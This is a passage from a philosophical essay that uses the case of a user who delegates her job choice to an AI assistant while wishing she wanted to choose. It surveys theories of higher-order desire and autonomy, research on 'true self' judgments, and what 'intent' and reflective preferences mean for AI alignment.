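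Even if Mira is an aspirant, she is hard to place in Frankfurt's scheme. Payne (2026), in *Can Aspirants Love Themselves?*, notes that aspirants are not wholehearted, because they are still working through a conflict between their old and new values. Callard goes further and argues that an aspirant imperfectly inhabits the outlook she is trying to acquire, neither identifying with it nor being alienated from it. Unlike the unwilling addict, who has already taken a side in his conflict, Mira might still be learning what one side of hers is.

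### Questions that would separate the readings

Mira's sentence is compatible with all of this, but she could answer some questions that would narrow it down.

- If she woke up tomorrow wanting to choose the job, would she want to act on that desire? With a second-order volition, she would say yes. If she is like the therapist, she would say no, or would ask the assistant to finish before the feeling got stronger.
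- Would she still have the wish if nobody could ever find out who chose? Simple guilt about her father should mostly disappear, though guilt that she has made her own might not.
- Would it be enough to approve the assistant's choice with one click, so that she could truthfully tell people that the final decision was hers? That might satisfy someone who feels guilty. An aspirant should find it as pointless as the good music student would find a grade she got without listening to any music.
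- What has she already done about it? A self-cultivator or an aspirant should be able to name something, even if it went badly. An admirer may be surprised by the question.
- What would she give up to have the wish come true? She might offer a free weekend, or accept a slightly worse job. If she would give up nothing, she probably only admires people who like deciding. But a high price wouldn't show which of the other readings is right, because guilt can be very unpleasant, and a dedicated therapist might pay a great deal for a craving he never means to satisfy.

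## Whether the higher-order desire speaks for the person

Suppose Mira answers those questions and turns out to have a second-order volition to choose her own job. On Frankfurt's account, the desire to choose is then more truly her own, and the desire to delegate is a bit like a force acting on her from outside. Unless her second-order wish has some authority that her request lacks, it doesn't follow that the wish shows what she really wants and the request shows only which desire was stronger on Saturday. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about where that authority could come from.

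### One more desire

Watson raised the difficulty in "Free Agency" (1975), four years after Frankfurt's paper. He argued that because a second-order volition is itself a desire, adding it to a conflict between desires increases the number of contenders but does not single out one of them as more the person's own than the others.

He asked whether someone could be a wanton about her second-order desires. Suppose Mira also wishes she would stop fretting about what kind of person she is and enjoy having an assistant. She then has two conflicting second-order desires. If she doesn't care which of them prevails, she is in the wanton addict's position, one level higher. If she does care, she has a third-order desire, and we can ask the same question about that desire.

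Suppose a desire counts as Mira's own only if she endorses it with a higher-order desire that is also her own. That desire then needs a still higher one, which starts an infinite regress, and nobody has infinitely many levels of desire. If the series stops, the highest desire is her own without endorsement from above. Something other than its order must then make it hers, and a first-order desire might have that feature too.

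Holton's *Free Will XII*, a handout for a metaphysics course, uses an example from the philosopher Jeanette Kennett to make the point without appealing to a regress. Someone wants to want strawberries because liking them would be socially useful. Her wish is second-order, but it hardly reveals more about her than her indifference to strawberries does. Mira's wish may well matter more than this one, but if so, it matters for some reason other than being second-order.

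### What she thinks is worth doing

Watson thought the important difference is between what a person values and what merely motivates her. He took the idea from Plato and contrasted it with a view he associated with Hume, on which reason only works out how to get what we already want. On Plato's view, reason also judges what is good, and to judge something good is already to want it. People therefore have at least two sources of motivation. Some desires come from their judgments about what is worth doing, and others, such as hunger or rage, arise regardless of those judgments.

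Watson's examples include a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees no value at all in injuring his opponent but wants to do it anyway. Watson thinks such cases are rare. More often we see some good in what we want, but our desire is out of proportion to it. Mira's case is closer to this more common kind, since a free Saturday is worth something to her even if she thinks choosing her own work is worth more.

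Watson distinguishes a person's *valuational system*, the considerations behind her all-things-considered judgments, from her *motivational system*, the considerations that move her to act. She is a free agent to the extent that her judgments determine what she does. We think of a kleptomaniac's thefts as unfree because his desire to steal operates independently of what he judges worth doing.

This is meant to avoid the regress because a person's values don't need approval from a higher level. She can reject one of her values only by relying on others, and if she rejected them all at once, she would have no point of view left to judge from. Watson also reverses Frankfurt's order of explanation. People deciding what to do usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires they would like to act on. So Mira might first judge that choosing her own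 work is worth several dull evenings. That judgment gives her a desire to choose, and the same reasons lead her to want to act on that desire. Her second-order volition is then a by-product of her judgment about what to do.

On Watson's account, we need to know what Mira judges best, but she didn't say. She may think she should choose, and have avoided it. Or she may think her evenings this month are better spent on other things, and still wish she were keener on choosing. In that case her request expresses her values, and the wish reflects a consideration she has taken into account and judged less important than her other reasons.

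Asking Mira might not be enough to find out what she values. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends they would set out, in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment, as defining a good and defensible life. He warns that a desire can colour someone's judgment for as long as it lasts. If Mira only ever calls choosing a job a waste of her life after three hours of reading job adverts, that is weak evidence of what she values.

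Holton raises two difficulties for this view. First, if valuing something is just desiring to desire it, as Lewis proposed, then Watson's account becomes something like Frankfurt's. Watson therefore needs valuing to be something else, but he concedes that it is hard to say anything non-trivial about what. Second, people sometimes act freely on a desire without thinking it best to do so. Watson later accepted this, noting that a person may do something because it is "fun, or thrilling". Mira, for example, might cheerfully hand over the decision while thinking that she probably ought to make it herself, and it would be odd to call her a victim of her own motives.

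### How Frankfurt tried to stop the regress

Frankfurt had anticipated the regress in 1971. He conceded that the series of higher orders has no theoretical limit, and that perhaps only common sense and "a saving fatigue" keep a person from continuing it forever. But he thought a person could end the series without cutting it off arbitrarily, by identifying *decisively* with one of her first-order desires. Her commitment then "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question about them. If Mira commits herself in this way to choosing her own work, she doesn't also need to check whether she has a third-order desire that supports it.

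Watson replied that Frankfurt's appeal to decisive commitment is either lame or an admission of defeat. If being decisive only means refusing to consider desires of a higher order, the refusal is arbitrary. If it means more, the commitment is what matters, and a person could just as well commit herself directly to a course of action, without any desires about desires. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, also finds Frankfurt's answer makeshift. He compares it to the rule against self-referring expressions that Bertrand Russell introduced to keep paradoxes out of set theory. Norris adds that if a commitment leaves no room for further questions, it is hard to see how the person remains free to reconsider it.

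In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), Frankfurt tried to show why stopping at a particular order of desire needn't be arbitrary. Someone who has added up a column of figures could keep checking her answer indefinitely, but she can reasonably stop once she is confident that more checking would give the same result. Similarly, a person may decide in favour of a desire without reservation, believing that further reflection would reveal no deeper conflict. Frankfurt held that such a decision makes the desire fully hers, and he called the resulting state wholeheartedness.

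This answers the charge of arbitrariness, and since a decision isn't a desire, it also answers the complaint that Frankfurt was only adding more competing desires. But Holton points out that the arithmetic example doesn't fit a person who is still in conflict. Mira knows she has a contrary desire, so she needs to take a side, which is different from predicting that no disagreement will turn up. Holton adds that Frankfurt doesn't analyse taking a side, certainly not in terms of desires, and so has given up the simple materials he started with.

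A decision can also fail to be one's own. The philosopher David Velleman imagined meeting an old friend to settle a minor difference, getting angrier as they talk, and parting on bad terms. He later realises that his grievances had formed into a resolution to end the friendship some weeks earlier, but he feels that he wasn't the one who made it. In a less dramatic case, Mira could decide on Monday that she is someone who chooses her own work, and wake up on Tuesday as torn as before.

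Frankfurt's next version, in "The Faintest Passion" (1992), did without the extra act. A person identifies with a desire if she endorses it with a higher-order desire and is *satisfied* with that endorsement, meaning that she has no tendency to change her attitudes. Satisfaction in this sense is an absence, so it doesn't need endorsing. If it were a feeling of contentment or an opinion about herself, we could ask whether she endorsed that too, and the regress would start again.

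On this version, the wish speaks for Mira if she has no inclination to get rid of it, even though she did the opposite on Saturday. If she regularly tries to talk herself out of it because she suspects it is only vanity, she isn't satisfied with it and doesn't fully identify with the desire it favours.

Michael Bratman, a philosopher best known for his work on intention and planning, objected that someone might be satisfied in this sense, with no tendency to change, because they are depressed or exhausted. Frankfurt had required that the person's lack of interest in changing come from their understanding of their own condition, which would exclude someone in a stupor. But a depressed person may understand their condition well enough. And the more weight Frankfurt puts on how people assess themselves, the closer his view comes to Watson's.

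Frankfurt began writing about *caring* in "The Importance of What We Care About" (1982), and the idea became central to his later work. To care about something is, roughly, to want it and to be committed to going on wanting it. A person who cares would be disposed to revive the desire if it began to fade. This helps with the case of the depressed person, who would let the desire fade and so does not care in this sense. It also makes identification something that lasts, whereas a second-order volition could be gone within an afternoon.

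What a person cares about can even stop them from carrying out a decision. Frankfurt describes a mother who decides, after careful thought, to give up her child for adoption, but can't go through with it when the time comes. She has less control over what she cares about than the 1987 paper might suggest, and it would be strange to say that the decision, rather than her love for the child, spoke for her.

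We could find out whether Mira cares about choosing by asking whether she would mind if the wish disappeared overnight. She might be sorry, as she would be to lose interest in a friend, or relieved to have one less thing to feel bad about. Neither answer would tell us how she came to care, but Frankfurt didn't think we needed to know that.

### Policies about what counts as a reason

Bratman agreed with Watson that being higher-order doesn't by itself give a desire authority, but he looked for the authority in plans instead of values. In essays from around 2000, he argued that it belongs to *self-governing policies*, which are general intentions about what to treat as a reason when deliberating. Someone who often wants revenge might adopt a policy of giving that desire no weight as a reason, though she may still feel it and may still give in to it.

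Bratman thinks self-governing policies speak for a person because they connect what she intended last year with what she does now, and let her make plans that she will carry out later. Philosophers in the tradition of John Locke hold that psychological connections like these make someone the same person over the years. A policy that helps sustain them therefore has a claim to be part of her point of view that a passing urge lacks. Bratman also kept a version of Frankfurt's idea of satisfaction, since he thinks a policy speaks for her only if it doesn't conflict with her other self-governing policies.

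Policies fill a gap in Watson's account, because a person's values often leave more than one option open. Mira could reasonably judge that making her own career choices and leaving them to others are about equally good ways to live, and then adopt a policy of doing one or the other. That policy would settle where she stands, although her judgment didn't require her to adopt it.

Bratman's account also shows how little Mira's message contains, since a wish is much less than a policy. If she had resolved not to let boredom count as a reason for giving away important decisions, her request would violate that policy. But perhaps she has long had a policy of leaving tedious things to whoever does them well, and the request applies it. If she has neither policy, Bratman's account doesn't settle which desire speaks for her, and perhaps none does yet.

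### How she came to want it

None of these accounts rules out a person whose values or higher-order desires someone else has tampered with. In his introduction to the anthology *Free Will*, Watson asks whether the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose rulers condition them to like their lives, might have effective second-order volitions. He admits that his own theory has the same problem. Holton imagines hypnotising someone into having a new second-order desire. If she then brings her other desires into line with it, Frankfurt's first account seems to imply that her will is free.

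Gerald Dworkin, who had developed a theory much like Frankfurt's at about the same time, added a condition to deal with such cases. In the 1970s he proposed that a person is autonomous only if she identifies with her motives and has *procedural independence*, meaning that her identification doesn't result from manipulation, deception or anything else that subverts her ability to reflect. It is hard to say which influences do this. All of Mira's desires have causes outside her, and a theory that ruled out every such influence would leave nobody autonomous. The condition has to rule out influences such as hypnosis while allowing others such as good teaching.

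In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), John Christman proposed that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she paid attention to how it developed and didn't resist, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. Her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and nothing can have impaired her ability to reflect. By this test, Mira would have to look at how she came to wish that she wanted to choose. If she learned that the wish began with her father's contempt for a neighbour who asked everyone for advice, she might be amused and keep it, or she might feel that her father had tricked her.

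Christman's test also applies to her desire to delegate. Perhaps choosing a job feels tedious because the site she uses shows four hundred near-identical adverts and a button that makes them go away. If she would have resented this had she noticed it, the test counts against that desire. People who suspect that a wish for self-reliance comes from upbringing often forget to ask where the wish for convenience came from.

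Frankfurt rejected historical conditions, which make a person's freedom depend on how she acquired her desires. He wrote in 1971 that someone else could be responsible, even morally responsible, for a person's having freedom of the will. On his view, two women whose desires are the same today, and arranged in the same way, are equally free, even if one grew into her desires and the other got them from a hypnotist. Dworkin and Christman think the hypnotist makes a difference. Further argument seems unlikely to move either side, but an observer who relies only on Mira's present state of mind to decide whether her higher-order desire speaks for her has in effect sided with Frankfurt.

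Dworkin is also the clearest source for the view that handing over decisions can be autonomous. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he argued that someone who wants to live under the discipline of a monastery or an army is not less autonomous for that reason alone. If autonomy required people to decide everything for themselves, it would be incompatible with loyalty to a cause, or with letting a doctor choose a treatment. He accepted that, on this view, even a person who wants always to do what someone else commands could be autonomous.

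Unlike the monk, Mira isn't happy with her own obedience. Under Dworkin's 1970s theory, this would have counted against her autonomy, since she doesn't identify with the desire that moves her. But by 1988 Dworkin had stopped requiring that a person's first-order and higher-order desires match. He now defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences, and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order ones. Mira exercises that capacity in her extra sentence. So by Dworkin's later standard, she can hand over the decision autonomously while wishing that she didn't want to.

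### When the lower desire is more truly hers

Some philosophers think that the request might have a better claim to speak for the person than the higher-order wish does. In "Hierarchical Analyses of Unfree Action" (1978), Irving Thalberg asked why we should grant that a second-order attitude is always more genuinely the person's own than a first-order desire, when it might be only a cowardly second thought.

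Marilyn Friedman gave this suspicion a social basis in "Autonomy and the Split-Level Self" (1986). She described a woman who was raised to believe that a wife belongs at home and sincerely accepts this as a principle. The woman is also frustrated and wants to live differently, but disapproves of these desires. A theory that gives authority to the higher level would treat her frustration as alien to her, when it may be the part of her that her upbringing didn't shape. Friedman proposed that a person should test her principles and desires against each other, and that autonomy consists in integrating the two.

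In "Praise, Blame and the Whole Self" (1999), Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder discuss Huckleberry Finn, who has grown up among slave owners and believes that helping Jim, a runaway slave, is stealing. Huck sets out to turn Jim in, but when he meets two men hunting runaways, he finds that he can't do it. He lies to protect his friend and then reproaches himself for being weak. If Huck's real self consists of his reflective judgments, then saving Jim wasn't really his doing, and he deserves no praise for it. Arpaly and Schroeder think he plainly does deserve praise. They argue that praise depends on how well a motive is integrated into the *whole* self, meaning how deep it goes and how well it fits with the person's other beliefs and desires. Huck's friendship with Jim goes deep, even though he believes that helping him is wrong.

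The case is as much a problem for Watson as for Frankfurt, because Huck both wishes he had different desires and judges that turning Jim in is the right thing to do.

One version of Mira resembles Huck. Her father ran a shop by himself and taught her that people who let others run their lives get what they deserve. In the earlier version, Mira's guilt would have stopped if he had changed his mind. This Mira has made the ideal her own and would go on believing it if he gave it up. But she lives quite differently. Her brother chose her pension, her friends choose the holidays, and she is glad of it. She runs a choir, which takes up most of her evenings, and she is good at it partly because she doesn't spend those evenings comparing options. She feels relieved when she sends the assistant her message. Half an hour later she wishes she wanted to decide, and the wish comes to her in her father's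 words.

It isn't obvious that the wish speaks for this Mira. Her desire to delegate fits her friendships, her choir and the way she has arranged her life for years. The ideal mostly makes her feel bad about things she doesn't intend to change. Arpaly and Schroeder's approach would probably favour the desire to delegate, and Friedman would at least want her to ask whether she has good reason to keep the ideal.

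On Watson's theory, the answer depends on whether Mira's ideal is something she values or only a habit of feeling. He describes someone who was raised to think that divorce is always to be avoided, and who still feels averse to it although he sees no justification for staying married. Such an aversion looks like a value because it comes with guilt and with words like "wicked", but Watson classes it with hunger and anger because it persists regardless of what the person judges. If Mira's ideal is only a feeling of this kind, Watson's theory supports her request. If she would defend the ideal in a cool moment, it supports the wish, and here Arpaly and Schroeder disagree with him.

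An inherited ideal can still be worth having, since this Mira may be an aspirant in Callard's sense. If her father's maxim led her to make a few choices herself and she began to enjoy making them, the ideal would become better integrated, and on the whole-self view it would carry more weight.

Huck's case may also persuade us for the wrong reason, namely that we agree with his friendship and reject his conscience. Imagine a boy with abolitionist principles who betrays a runaway out of deep, long-standing loyalty to slave-owning friends. His loyalty could be as well integrated as Huck's, and Arpaly and Schroeder's theory implies that the betrayal reflects on him as fully as helping Jim reflects on Huck. But many readers would feel that the boy's principles were his real self and his loyalty was a lapse. If so, they are judging which side is real by which side they agree with.

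### Where observers find the true self

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found this pattern in ordinary judgments about other people. They ran three studies of what people count as someone's "true self". In the first, 130 participants read about people who had changed for the better, for the worse, or in a neutral way, such as switching to a different kind of computer. In one example of moral change, a deadbeat father became a loving one, or the reverse. For each change, participants said whether it came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" learned from society or others, or from neither. They attributed improvements to the true self more often than deteriorations. The effect was large (partial eta squared = 0.39, where 0.14 is conventionally considered large).

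The second study, with 201 participants, used changes that liberals and conservatives tend to judge differently, such as an atheist becoming religious or a sexist coming to believe in equality. Both groups were more inclined to see a change as the true self emerging when it fitted their own politics, but the effect was small (0.04).

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans and replicated both results. Participants attributed an average of 2.72 out of four improvements to the true self, compared with 2.14 out of four deteriorations and 1.46 out of four neutral changes. The political effect was 0.35, much larger than in the original. On a nine-point scale, liberals rated changes in a liberal direction 6.11 and changes in a conservative direction 4.89, while conservatives rated them 5.57 and 6.63, respectively.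 Participants still attributed more than half of the deteriorations to the true self, so moral approval influences these judgments but doesn't fully determine them.

Those two studies are about changes in a person, while Mira's conflict occurs at a single time. The third study from 2014, which Lee and Feldman didn't repeat, is closer to her case. Some participants read about a man who felt a strong distaste for gay people but believed on reflection that homosexuality was perfectly acceptable. Others read about a man who wanted to sleep with men but believed on reflection that it was wrong. Liberals tended to say that the accepting belief belonged to the man's true self and that the disapproving one didn't, and conservatives tended to say the reverse. If people identified the true self with reflection, both groups would have said that each belief belonged to it.

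That study set a belief against an urge, so it doesn't directly test whether people favour higher-order desires. An experiment in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) comes closer. It uses a pair of stories written for an earlier study and loosely based on Huckleberry Finn. In one, a man believes in racial equality but sometimes feels a pull toward discrimination and acts on it. In the other, he believes in advancing his own race but sometimes feels a pull toward equality and acts on that. In both, he wishes he could stop feeling the pull, so he has a second-order desire to be rid of the first-order desire he acts on.

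The 54 students judged the two men differently. On a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 9 (strong disagreement), they gave an average of 4.07 to the statement that the man's true self drew him toward equality, and 5.63 to the matching statement about discrimination. They also agreed more that he actually valued equality (4.41) than that he valued discrimination (6.63). Their ratings of how far his beliefs and feelings drew him in each direction hardly differed between the stories. If they had gone by whether a desire was first-order or second-order, they should have answered the same way in both cases. The sample was small, however, and an average of 4.07 is only mild agreement.

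Another of the paper's experiments, with 139 adults, found that even judgments about whether someone had given in depended on approval of what he did. Each participant read about either a professional assassin or a robber who abandoned what he had judged best. Across both stories, the average rating for weakness of will was 5.73 out of 9 when the man resolved to quit but then killed or stole for money, and 2.74 when he resolved to carry on but his conscience got the better of him. Anyone who describes Mira as having given in to convenience may therefore already be favoring one of her desires over the other.

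*The True Self*, by Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, reviews evidence that people tend to place any trait they think good in the true self, whether or not it is a moral trait. It also reports that the tendency appears in Russia, Singapore and Colombia as well as in the West, and even among misanthropes. Mira's case may not be a moral one, since nobody is harmed whoever picks her job. The tendency could still affect how people judge it, because many people think self-reliance is good and many others think it is good to let go of needless worry.

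Asking Mira which desire is really hers wouldn't fully solve the problem. Strohminger and her colleagues found that people see their own true selves as good, just as they do other people's. Lee and Feldman's participants rated their own true selves at 82.8 out of 100 for moral goodness, and the average person's at 71.8. If Mira admires people who decide for themselves, she may say that the wish is the real her because she admires it. Her answer would still be useful because it shows what she values, but it wouldn't be independent evidence of which desire is really hers.

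These experiments show how people use the phrase "true self", and people could be using it badly, so the results don't refute any of the philosophers. But they give anyone judging Mira's case a reason to distrust a quick verdict. A careers adviser who prizes independence will tend to think her wish reflects the real Mira, while a friend who thinks she worries too much will tend to think her request does. Each will feel that they have discovered something about Mira. An AI system that learned from human judgments could well reproduce its raters' view and describe it as what the user really wants.

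One way to check a judgment about Mira is to reverse her case. The reluctant decider makes all her own choices and wishes she could bring herself to hand them over. Her desires have the same structure as Mira's, with the contents swapped. Someone who sides with the higher-order desire in Mira's case but against it in the reluctant decider's may have a good reason, such as a difference in how the two women came to have their desires. But someone who can't name a reason is probably judging both cases by their own opinion of self-reliance.

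The accounts in this dispute do give such reasons. The table applies them to Mira on the assumption that she has a second-order volition to choose for herself but has handed over the decision.

| Account | Verdict on Mira | Further fact needed |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, 1971 | The desire to choose is more truly hers | Whether she has committed herself to it decisively |
| Frankfurt, 1987 | The desire to choose is hers if she has decided for it without reservation | Whether that decision left her undivided |
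| Frankfurt, 1992 | The desire to choose is hers if she is satisfied with endorsing it | Whether she has any tendency to give up the wish, and if not, why not |
| Frankfurt on caring | The desire to choose is hers if she cares about choosing | Whether she would try to keep the desire alive if it faded |
| Watson | Whichever course she judges best speaks for her | What she would say in a cool moment about the worth of choosing |
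| Bratman | Her wish alone doesn't settle it | Whether she has a policy about handing over decisions, and whether her other policies conflict with it |
| Dworkin, 1988 | She can delegate autonomously despite the conflict | Whether she can still reflect on her desires and try to change them, free of manipulation |
| Christman | Either desire could be autonomous, or neither | Whether she would have resisted the way each desire developed |
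| Thalberg | The order of the wish gives it no special claim | Whether the wish is more than a timid second thought |
| Friedman | Neither level has automatic authority | Whether her ideal of self-reliance survives a test against her other desires |
| Arpaly and Schroeder | The better-integrated desire reflects more of her | How deep each desire goes, and how well it fits the rest of her life |

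## What "intent" means in intent alignment

A developer who wants an assistant to do what Mira wants must choose a target for it before philosophers agree on which of her desires represents her. The phrase "intent alignment" gives little help with that choice, because in Christiano's usage the intent is the AI's, and what the person, H, contributes is only the vaguer "what H wants".

Developers now use "intent" for the person's side too. OpenAI's October 2026 announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists "faithfulness to human intent" first among five values for the company's models. Mira's intent in this sense looks plain, since she intends the assistant to pick her job. But she also has a wish about her own motives, and a developer can't tell from the word "intent" whether that wish should count.

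### Six things an assistant could follow

Gabriel considers an AI that serves one person, as Mira's does, and goes through six things it could align with. He finds a difficulty with each.

| What the assistant follows | What it does for Mira | Why her second-order desire doesn't quite fit |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Picks the job, because she told it to | She expressed a wish but gave no instruction about it |
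| Expressed intentions | Picks the job in the way she meant, even where her wording was loose | She intends to delegate, and may have no intention of changing her desires |
| Revealed preferences | Picks the job, because her behavior suggests that she prefers not to choose | The desire she wishes were stronger is not the one that moved her |
| Informed preferences | Does what she would want if she were rational and informed | She has the wish now, and more information might strengthen it or remove it |
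| Interests | Does what is objectively best for her | Wanting to have a desire doesn't make the desire good for her |
| Values | Does what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines that | Her wish needn't be a moral judgment |

Mira's wish resembles several of these options. She expressed it, as people express intentions, and it concerns a version of herself she would prefer, which makes it similar to an informed preference. It fits none of them exactly because Gabriel's list doesn't distinguish desires by order. Most of his options could apply to desires of either order. Mira could instruct the assistant to make her keener on choosing. She could reveal a preference about her own preferences by signing up for an evening course on career planning. It might also be in her interest to enjoy making decisions. So a developer who picks an option, such as informed preferences, still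 has to say whether it covers what Mira would want done about the job, what she would want to want, or both.

Gabriel objects to revealed preferences partly because people adapt what they want to what they have come to expect, so someone who has had few opportunities may ask for less than she would otherwise want. Suppose Mira spent six years at a firm that moved staff between posts without consulting them, and gradually stopped wanting a say. Her request would then result from that adaptation, and her wish might be what remains of an older desire. But wishes adapt too. A person who never had help may have learned to admire self-reliance because nothing else was available.

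Gabriel thinks informed preferences may come closer to what people authentically want. But he points out that an AI can't learn them from observation alone, because someone has to apply a corrective filter to the preferences people show. For Mira, the choice of filter could decide the case. A filter that removes the effects of her old firm would favour the wish, while one that removes the effects of her father's disapproval would favour the request.

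He prefers guiding principles that combine some direction by the user with limits on what the AI may do. An example is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which leaves people free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. That is a sensible way to handle a user who wants help with fraud. But Mira's choice affects only herself, so under the harm principle the assistant would still follow her direction, and she has given it a request and a wish that conflict.

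### What she wishes now and what she would want after thought

Mira's second-order desire can differ from her *reflective preference*, which is what she would want after informed and careful thought, whether or not she wants it now. She holds her second-order volition today, and she may have formed it for a poor reason or for none.

Suppose Mira has a second-order volition to choose her own job, because she believes that people who pick their own work end up caring more about it. She has never compared this belief with her own life. If she did, she would remember that she spent five weeks choosing her first job, hated the process, and left within a year. A friend put her name forward for the second, she accepted without much thought, and she was happy there until the funding ran out. She would conclude that the belief is false in her case. She would still want the assistant to choose, and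 would stop wishing she felt differently.

She hasn't had that Sunday. The assistant would give the decision back to her if it followed the second-order volition she has today, but it would accept an offer if it followed her reflective preference. Her reflective preference agrees with the request she made on impulse, and careful thought would remove her higher-order desire. "Follow the higher-order desire" and "follow what she would want on reflection" are therefore different policies, even though both sound like siding with her better self.

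The earlier assumption that Mira is informed doesn't exclude this case. She knows all about the jobs and what she is handing over, but she hasn't considered her own history.

A person can also have a reflective preference that conflicts with his request without having a second-order desire that does. A wholehearted delegator has no wish to be more interested in choosing, but after a similar Sunday he might discover that he would rather choose. An assistant that watched only for remarks like Mira's would not notice this conflict.

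A Sunday is also an arbitrary length of time to reflect. After a month of talking to friends who love their work, Mira might decide that her first job was a fluke and regain the wish. Any developer who tells an assistant to follow reflective preferences has to address how long the imagined reflection lasts, what it includes, and who else takes part.

### Wants on reflection in alignment research

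Christiano has leaned toward a reflective reading for years. In *Approval-directed agents* (2014), he described an AI that estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. He later described the target as people's *short-term preferences on reflection*. "On reflection" rules out snap reactions, and "short-term" limits the target to what the person would want the AI to do in the near future, so nobody has to first work out everything they value about the long run. A person can be confident that she wouldn't want her AI to deceive her or escape her control, even if she has no settled view about what makes a life good.

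This partly helps with Mira's case. The assistant would consider how she would rate "accept the offer from the museum" if she thought about it at length, and it could give her wish whatever weight she would give it. In the version with the two earlier jobs, she would approve. In a version where she still had the wish, she might still approve because she could practise on smaller decisions, or she might give a higher rating to "ask her to choose between the last two offers".

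But considering the offer at length is much of what Mira wanted to avoid, so the assistant can only predict what she would conclude. If she is an aspirant in Callard's sense, she would learn what is good about choosing by making choices, so the assistant has to predict the effects of that experience as well as of further thought. She might rate the action very differently after the experience than after thought alone, and Christiano's phrase doesn't specify which judgment to use.

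The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a much more ambitious target in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He wanted an AI that was powerful enough to shape the future of humanity to act on what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and "were more the people we wished we were". It would act on these wishes to the extent that they agreed.

That last condition is largely about second-order desires. Knowing more and thinking faster may change what a person wants, but the AI would still need to know which of her desires to treat as flaws. A man who hates his brother might go on hating him even with perfect information. To calculate what he would want if he were more the person he wished he were, the AI has to know whether he wishes he could stop. If he does, it discounts the hatred, but if he is proud of it, the condition gives no reason to. The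 AI therefore relies on his wish where it would otherwise need a moral theory. People also wish for things other than desires, such as patience or a better memory, but their wishes about their own wants bear most directly on what the AI is trying to work out, which is what they would want.

Yudkowsky proposed his formula for humanity as a whole, not as a rule for a job-search assistant. Applied to Mira alone, it would take her message more seriously than "do what the user says" would, because the person she wishes she were wants to choose her own job.

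However, the formula doesn't fix whose wish counts. If the AI starts from the wish Mira has today, it will imagine someone who enjoys choosing, and that person will probably want the decision back. If it first imagines that she knows more, including what she would have remembered on that Sunday, the wish disappears before the AI can use it. Changing the order of two conditions in the formula reverses the result. Yudkowsky's formula also says that the extrapolation should proceed as we wish it to, but this helps only if Mira has a view about the order, and hardly anybody has one.

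Even with the order fixed, wanting what an improved Mira wants might be a mistake. In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that a person's good depends on what an idealised version of him would want his actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and craves milk because it reminds him of home. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. The informed Lonnie is in effect advising someone else, and takes that person's condition into account.

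The Mira who loves choosing would happily spend several evenings comparing offers. If asked to advise the actual Mira, who would be bored throughout, she might tell her to let the assistant do it this time, or to put up with the boredom because that was how her own enjoyment began. Copying what the improved Mira would do for herself ignores what she would advise the actual Mira to do.

### Any ideal needs a standard

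Matija Franklin and colleagues argue more generally, in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, that an account of someone's idealised preferences presupposes preferences about preferences. So a developer can't avoid second-order desires by aiming at what users would want in ideal conditions.

The reason becomes clear when we ask what would count as idealising Mira. A week of career counselling would change what she wants, and so would a month at a monastery, a persuasive advert or a mild sedative. Only some of these would improve her preferences, and someone has to supply the standard for deciding which. If the standard is to be Mira's, it will consist of what she would like her preferences to be, or of how she is willing for them to change. Franklin and his colleagues treat preferences about how one's preferences change as a separate kind. Mira might want to enjoy choosing but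 still object if the assistant brought this about by feeding her stories of people whose agents had ruined their careers.

Some corrections seem to need no permission from Mira. If she has added up a salary wrongly, the assistant can use the right total without asking whether she wants the correction. Such corrections cover much of what people mean by an informed preference. But reflection can also change what she cares about, and then the developer must use either Mira's view of which changes are welcome or someone else's. Using hers raises Watson's question again, since her preferences about her preferences might themselves be the product of haste or pressure.

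Some researchers conclude that preferences, of whatever order, are the wrong thing to align AI with. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences leave out much of the content of human values, and that ranking all of someone's options on one scale hides the possibility that the values behind them can't be compared that way. It proposes aligning an assistant with standards appropriate to its social role, which the people affected would negotiate. On this approach, the developer would ask what a good assistant owes someone like Mira. A human recruitment agent might have a duty to confirm with a client before accepting on her behalf, even if she had said she wanted to be spared the trouble. With a standard like that, the developer could decide what the assistant should do without working out what Mira really wants. But people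 would still have to agree on the standard, and they could disagree about Mira's case for the same reasons that she is hard to advise now.

Joe Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), call for "thick" models of value, which have enough structure for an AI to tell a lasting value from a passing preference. Utility functions and free text don't reliably allow this. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), for example, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Edelman describe a value by listing what a person attends to when making a choice that reflects it. Mira's message doesn't show whether she values choosing her own work or only thinks she is supposed to, but a list like this would. If she values it, she should be able to say what she would look for while choosing, perhaps signs that she would learn something or that the people there argue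 openly. If she can say only that choosing is what grown-ups do, the list would be nearly empty, and her wish would look more like a social expectation.

An aspirant would leave it nearly empty too, because she doesn't yet know what there is to attend to. A structured account of value describes Mira well if she already has the value, but less well if she is still trying to acquire it. Separating a value from a preference also doesn't determine how much each should count on a Saturday morning when she has asked for something else.

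### Anthropic's constitution

Companies that build assistants have had to write guidance without waiting for any of this. Anthropic published Claude's constitution in January 2026 and still had it on its website in late November, with an almost unchanged preface. To be helpful, Claude is supposed to pay attention to five things about the person it is working for, and Mira's wish fits awkwardly with each.

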